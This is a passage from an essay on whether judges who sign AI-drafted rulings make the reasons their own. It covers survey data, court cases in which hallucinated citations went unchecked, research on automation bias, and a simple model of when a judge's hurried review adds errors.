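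Or she might read the whole file, decide for the buyer, and have the program write the reasons. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, calls such texts "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else writes and the judge endorses afterwards. She can do this honestly on Schwartzman's account of sincerity, which requires only that she believe the published reason is good enough, but she has to read the draft closely enough to form that belief. If she checks only that the buyer wins, the reasons aren't hers. Re imagines a court that goes further and has AI attach explanations to its one-line orders. Such an explanation might have nothing to do with why the judge ruled as she did.

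In the last arrangement, the program reads the file first and proposes that the seller pay £500, with two pages of reasons. The judge can still make the ruling her own by reading the messages and checking whether the seller's best argument survives. But suppose she signs because the program was right in the last two hundred cases. That record is a good reason to expect the ruling to be correct, but it is evidence about the program, not about the gearbox in dispute. She believes only that some good reason probably justifies the order, not that the stated reason does.

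At that point the reasons are no longer hers. This can happen in any of the three arrangements, since a judge can also trust a summary or a draft because of the program's track record, but it happens most easily when the program goes first. One test is to tell her a week later that the seller has found a precedent about noisy gearboxes, and ask whether her ruling still stands. The ruling wasn't really hers if she has to ask the program before she can answer.

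### How many judges use AI?

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 email survey of 502 US federal judges, randomly sampled from a list of 1,738. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

The 60% figure is easy to overinterpret. It includes judges who "rarely" use AI, and the list of tools included the AI research features of Westlaw and Lexis, databases that American lawyers already use. Only six appeals judges replied. Judges who find AI interesting may also have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they preferred to keep quiet about it. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had ever used AI, the true share in the sample would be about 14%. That figure isn't credible either, but it shows how much the result depends on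 the judges who didn't reply.

The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). Judges mostly seem to use AI for work that comes before a decision. Their staff may also use it. A third of judges permit or encourage AI use in their chambers, about a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. About 45% said their court's administrators had offered no training.

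It is harder to find out how state courts use AI. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) describes a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County, of whom about 15 (10 to 12%) responded. Several respondents had tried AI and stopped using it after it gave them inaccurate information.

### Rulings that nobody had checked

The two federal judges who withdrew rulings in 2025 both had a review process, and in both cases the ruling went out without it.

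Neals, the New Jersey judge, said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities case, against his chambers' policy, and that an early draft then went onto the docket by mistake on 30 June (Neals, 2025). More than three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about the errors. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's letter of inquiry (2025), they said the opinion attributed statements to their clients that they had never made, credited quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and got the outcomes of some cited cases wrong.

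A law clerk for a judge in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. The judge says an unreviewed draft was posted by mistake and attributes its errors to "a lapse in human oversight" (Wingate, 2025). A second clerk now checks every draft before the judge sees it, and staff attach a printout of every case it cites.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings. Neither judge explained in his letter how he came to sign a draft that had skipped the review process. Wingate wrote that the mistakes were not in the core legal reasoning or the judgment on the merits. He may well be right, but then the text he issued wasn't a reliable account of what had decided the case.

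A California case, *Campos and Munoz*, shows that a signature can hide a lack of review even when nobody at the court has used AI. A man wanted shared custody of a dog that had stayed with his former partner, and her lawyer relied on two precedents that did not exist. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled for the woman and told the man's lawyer to write up the order, a common practice in some trial courts. His lawyer copied the two fictitious cases into the order, and the commissioner approved it.

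The woman said that one of the cases came from a Reddit article about pet custody battles, which a friend had sent her. The case passed from her to her lawyer, then to the man's lawyer and finally to the court, and apparently no one looked it up. When the man objected on appeal, the woman's lawyer insisted that the case was real and supplied further details, which were also fictitious. The lawyer later conceded that these details might have come from AI tools, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026).

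In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on the invented cases. It fined the woman's lawyer $5,000 but upheld the order, because the man's own lawyer had drafted it and never objected. A week later the court added to one of the opinion's footnotes, in an order that the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints. California already tells judges who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify the output. In the new text, the court says it is "equally important" for judges who don't use generative AI to verify the citations in orders that lawyers submit to them.

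In the second, worse case, a mother in Fresno sought a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's closing brief cited a nonexistent case and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly pointed out both errors. Judge Irene Luna then ruled for the father in a decision that copied that part of his brief almost word for word, changing the mother's name to "Mother" but keeping a missing space after a section sign. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), the California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge, some 17 months after the original decision. Its opinion doesn't mention AI.

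That opinion also quotes the appeal court in the dog case, which accepted that a judge might have reached the same result through real law but found that "the path the court took" was an abuse of discretion. Like the Quebec ruling on an arbitrator's invented authorities, this is hard to reconcile with Volokh's view that only the quality of the judgment matters. He could answer that an opinion with fake precedents is a bad opinion, and that his graders would mark it down if they noticed the fakes.

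In all four cases, a lawyer for one of the parties found the errors. The seller in the car dispute probably wouldn't have a lawyer. Speakers at the conference that Saxena covered said that three-quarters of litigants in American courts have no lawyer, and that some judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning. Invented cases are about the easiest error to catch, because anyone can search for them in a database. If a judge had signed a draft that overlooked a text message, the draft might contain nothing that anyone could look up to discover the mistake.

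### Do people check what a program gives them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Few experiments on it involve judges, so the evidence for courts is mostly indirect.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which members of the public judged a series of defendants. They saw a supposed AI system's assessment of each case either before or after making their own. Wrong assessments made their judgments less accurate, particularly when shown first. This supports Shenzhen's practice of having the judge decide before the program does, rather than the American Arbitration Association's practice of having the program go first.

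In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge making real bail decisions received a computer-generated risk score and recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, but not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the results in 2024 and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. The score would have done worse on its own. So judges don't always simply approve what a program recommends, but keeping a human in charge did not combine the strengths of both in this trial.

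A risk score is easier to ignore than two pages of good legal prose. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people used an AI's help to judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer questions from the American law school entrance test. They were more likely to accept the AI's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Better programs may make human review worse. For his 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with the help of an algorithm. Recruiters with a better algorithm were less accurate than those with a worse one, because they put in less effort. If judges behave the same way, they will review a program's output least carefully when the program is good enough to be worth using.

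Legal training doesn't stop a suggested number from influencing a sentence. In a 2006 study, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals, most of them junior lawyers, to roll a pair of dice and then sentence a shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total three or nine. Those who rolled nine gave an average of nearly eight months, compared with just over five for those who rolled three, though they all knew the roll was irrelevant to the case. A program's suggestion of thirty months for the burglar would at least relate to his case, so a judge would have more reason to be drawn towards it.

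A simple way for a court to reduce this risk is to have the judge record a provisional result, with a sentence or two of reasons, before she opens the program's draft. She would have to read the file first, which would take the time the program was supposed to save.

### Judges already sign what clerks write

Law clerks, usually recent graduates, draft the vast majority of American judicial opinions, according to work Re cites. Re compares a judge's chambers to an artist's studio, where a master oversees the apprentices' work and then signs it. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) traces the practice to Horace Gray, a Supreme Court justice who paid the first clerk himself. Congress began funding clerks for the court in 1886, and the profession has coped with the practice since. Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, thinks there is a strong argument that AI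 is just a particularly capable clerk.

Ehrlich describes an appeal court in Riverside that sends both sides a tentative opinion before they argue the case. The judges sometimes discuss "what the tentative says" as if none of them had helped write it, probably because a staff attorney wrote it. He thinks such a court could easily start using tentative opinions openly drafted by AI and ask the lawyers what the analysis got wrong.

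This comparison answers the objection that a ruling drafted by a program isn't the judge's own because she didn't choose the words. By that standard, most American rulings already aren't the judge's own. Whatever makes a clerk's draft hers, such as reading it, testing it and agreeing with it, could also make a program's draft hers.

Since 2025, the most obvious difference between an AI program and a law clerk has been that the program may invent cases. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told ABA Journal that she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making one up. The California judge Barmann (2026) writes in *Don't sign blind* that trial courts used to assume that any authority a lawyer cited existed. A judge who checks a program's draft as she would a clerk's may therefore be looking for the wrong mistakes. This difference probably won't last, because software can check automatically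 whether a case exists, so it only justifies holding off on AI drafts for now.

The more durable difference is that a clerk can tell the judge that an opinion won't work. Judges say an opinion "will not write" when the reasons for it prove inadequate as someone tries to set them down. Re expects judges to discover that some opinions "wouldn't AI-write" too, which could happen if the judge works closely with the program. But if she just tells it to justify an order for £500, it will very likely produce something fluent, whereas a clerk who has spent three days failing to justify the order will usually tell her so. The court could have the program draft both results and report which was harder to defend, though that only helps if someone reads the report.

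Different judges also have different clerks, who may see the same case differently. A court loses that variety if all its judges use the same program.

Neals's case complicates any contrast between AI and trustworthy human assistants, since it was the intern who broke the rules in his chambers. Neals responded by putting his ban on generative AI in research and drafting into writing. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A ban doesn't address the problem of unread drafts, and Wingate's second reader would catch an invented case whether a person or an AI had invented it.

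Re is less worried about mistakes than about what happens when good opinions become easy to produce. He suggests that once everyone knows a program can write an excellent defence of almost any result in a contested case, people may stop reading opinions and look at other things, including who wrote them. Judges might then refuse AI help to keep the authority that comes with authorship, and the public might admire them as it admires chess grandmasters, who still play though computers play better. If he is right, readers will care more about a judge's signature just as AI makes it easier for judges to sign opinions they haven't read.

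### Promote the drafter or keep the signature?

Volokh would promote a program from drafting to deciding once judges almost never had to correct it, as a law firm promotes a good associate. The experiments on automation bias suggest a problem with that evidence. A judge who corrects 1% of a program's drafts may have an excellent program, or she may have stopped reading them. A firm has the same difficulty with its associates, but it also hears from clients and opposing lawyers when briefs are bad. A court could get better evidence for promotion by picking a few hundred disputes at random, having judges decide them without seeing the program's results, and comparing the judges' decisions with the program's.

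Would it hurt to keep the judge's signature anyway? In terms of errors, it could. Let *e* be the share of rulings the program gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewing judge corrects, and *s* the share of correct rulings that she spoils by changing them. Her review reduces the number of wrong rulings only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,s$$

The program that gets 3% of car disputes wrong makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases. A hurried judge who catches one error in ten corrects 30 of them. If she also changes 1% of the 9,700 correct rulings, perhaps because she likes one of the parties, she adds 97 new errors, and the total rises to 367. At that catch rate, she lowers the total only if she changes fewer than about 0.3% of the correct rulings. A judge who approves everything leaves the total at 300.

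Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the broader case against nominal oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift blame onto the person who was supposed to be watching. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

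A nominal signature also weakens the appeal process. Appeal judges usually defer to a trial judge's view of the facts because she heard and weighed the evidence. If she approved the program's draft in thirty seconds, they would be deferring to a judgment that no person had made. The seller would also have less reason to appeal, because he would believe that a human had already considered his argument about the noise. If the ruling were openly labelled as the program's, he would know that no judge had heard him yet, and the appeal court could consider the case afresh.

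A judge who spends thirty seconds on each of 10,000 disputes spends about 83 hours in total. If 500 losers appealed, the same 83 hours would give each of them ten minutes. Ten minutes is short for a hearing, but it is better than a signature, and the time would go to people who think something went wrong. The court would still need random checks on rulings that nobody appealed, since some losers would have a good case and not know it.

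The case for requiring a judge's signature is stronger than these figures suggest. Ehrlich thinks AI can already do most of what we ask of judges, but lacks the conscience to see when a legally correct result is unacceptable. A judge who skims every ruling might still stop at one that would put a family on the street. Without her, the family would have to rely on an appeal that might come too late. She can also refuse to sign if a ministry interferes with the program. But both arguments depend on her reading what she signs, and Ehrlich himself worries that the overwork that drives courts to use AI will leave judges without time to check its rulings.

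What the signature would replace also matters. For the £500 dispute, an openly automated ruling with a cheap appeal seems better than a judge's thirty-second review, provided that blind comparisons have shown the program to be good. It is more honest with the seller, and it lets the judge spend her time on cases where someone has asked for it. But the burglar can appeal only after a court has condemned him, and he may spend months in prison before a human considers his case. If Susienka or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right about what he is owed, neither a skimmed draft nor a later appeal provides it. The judge would have to read his file, hear him and settle on a sentence before seeing what the program proposed.
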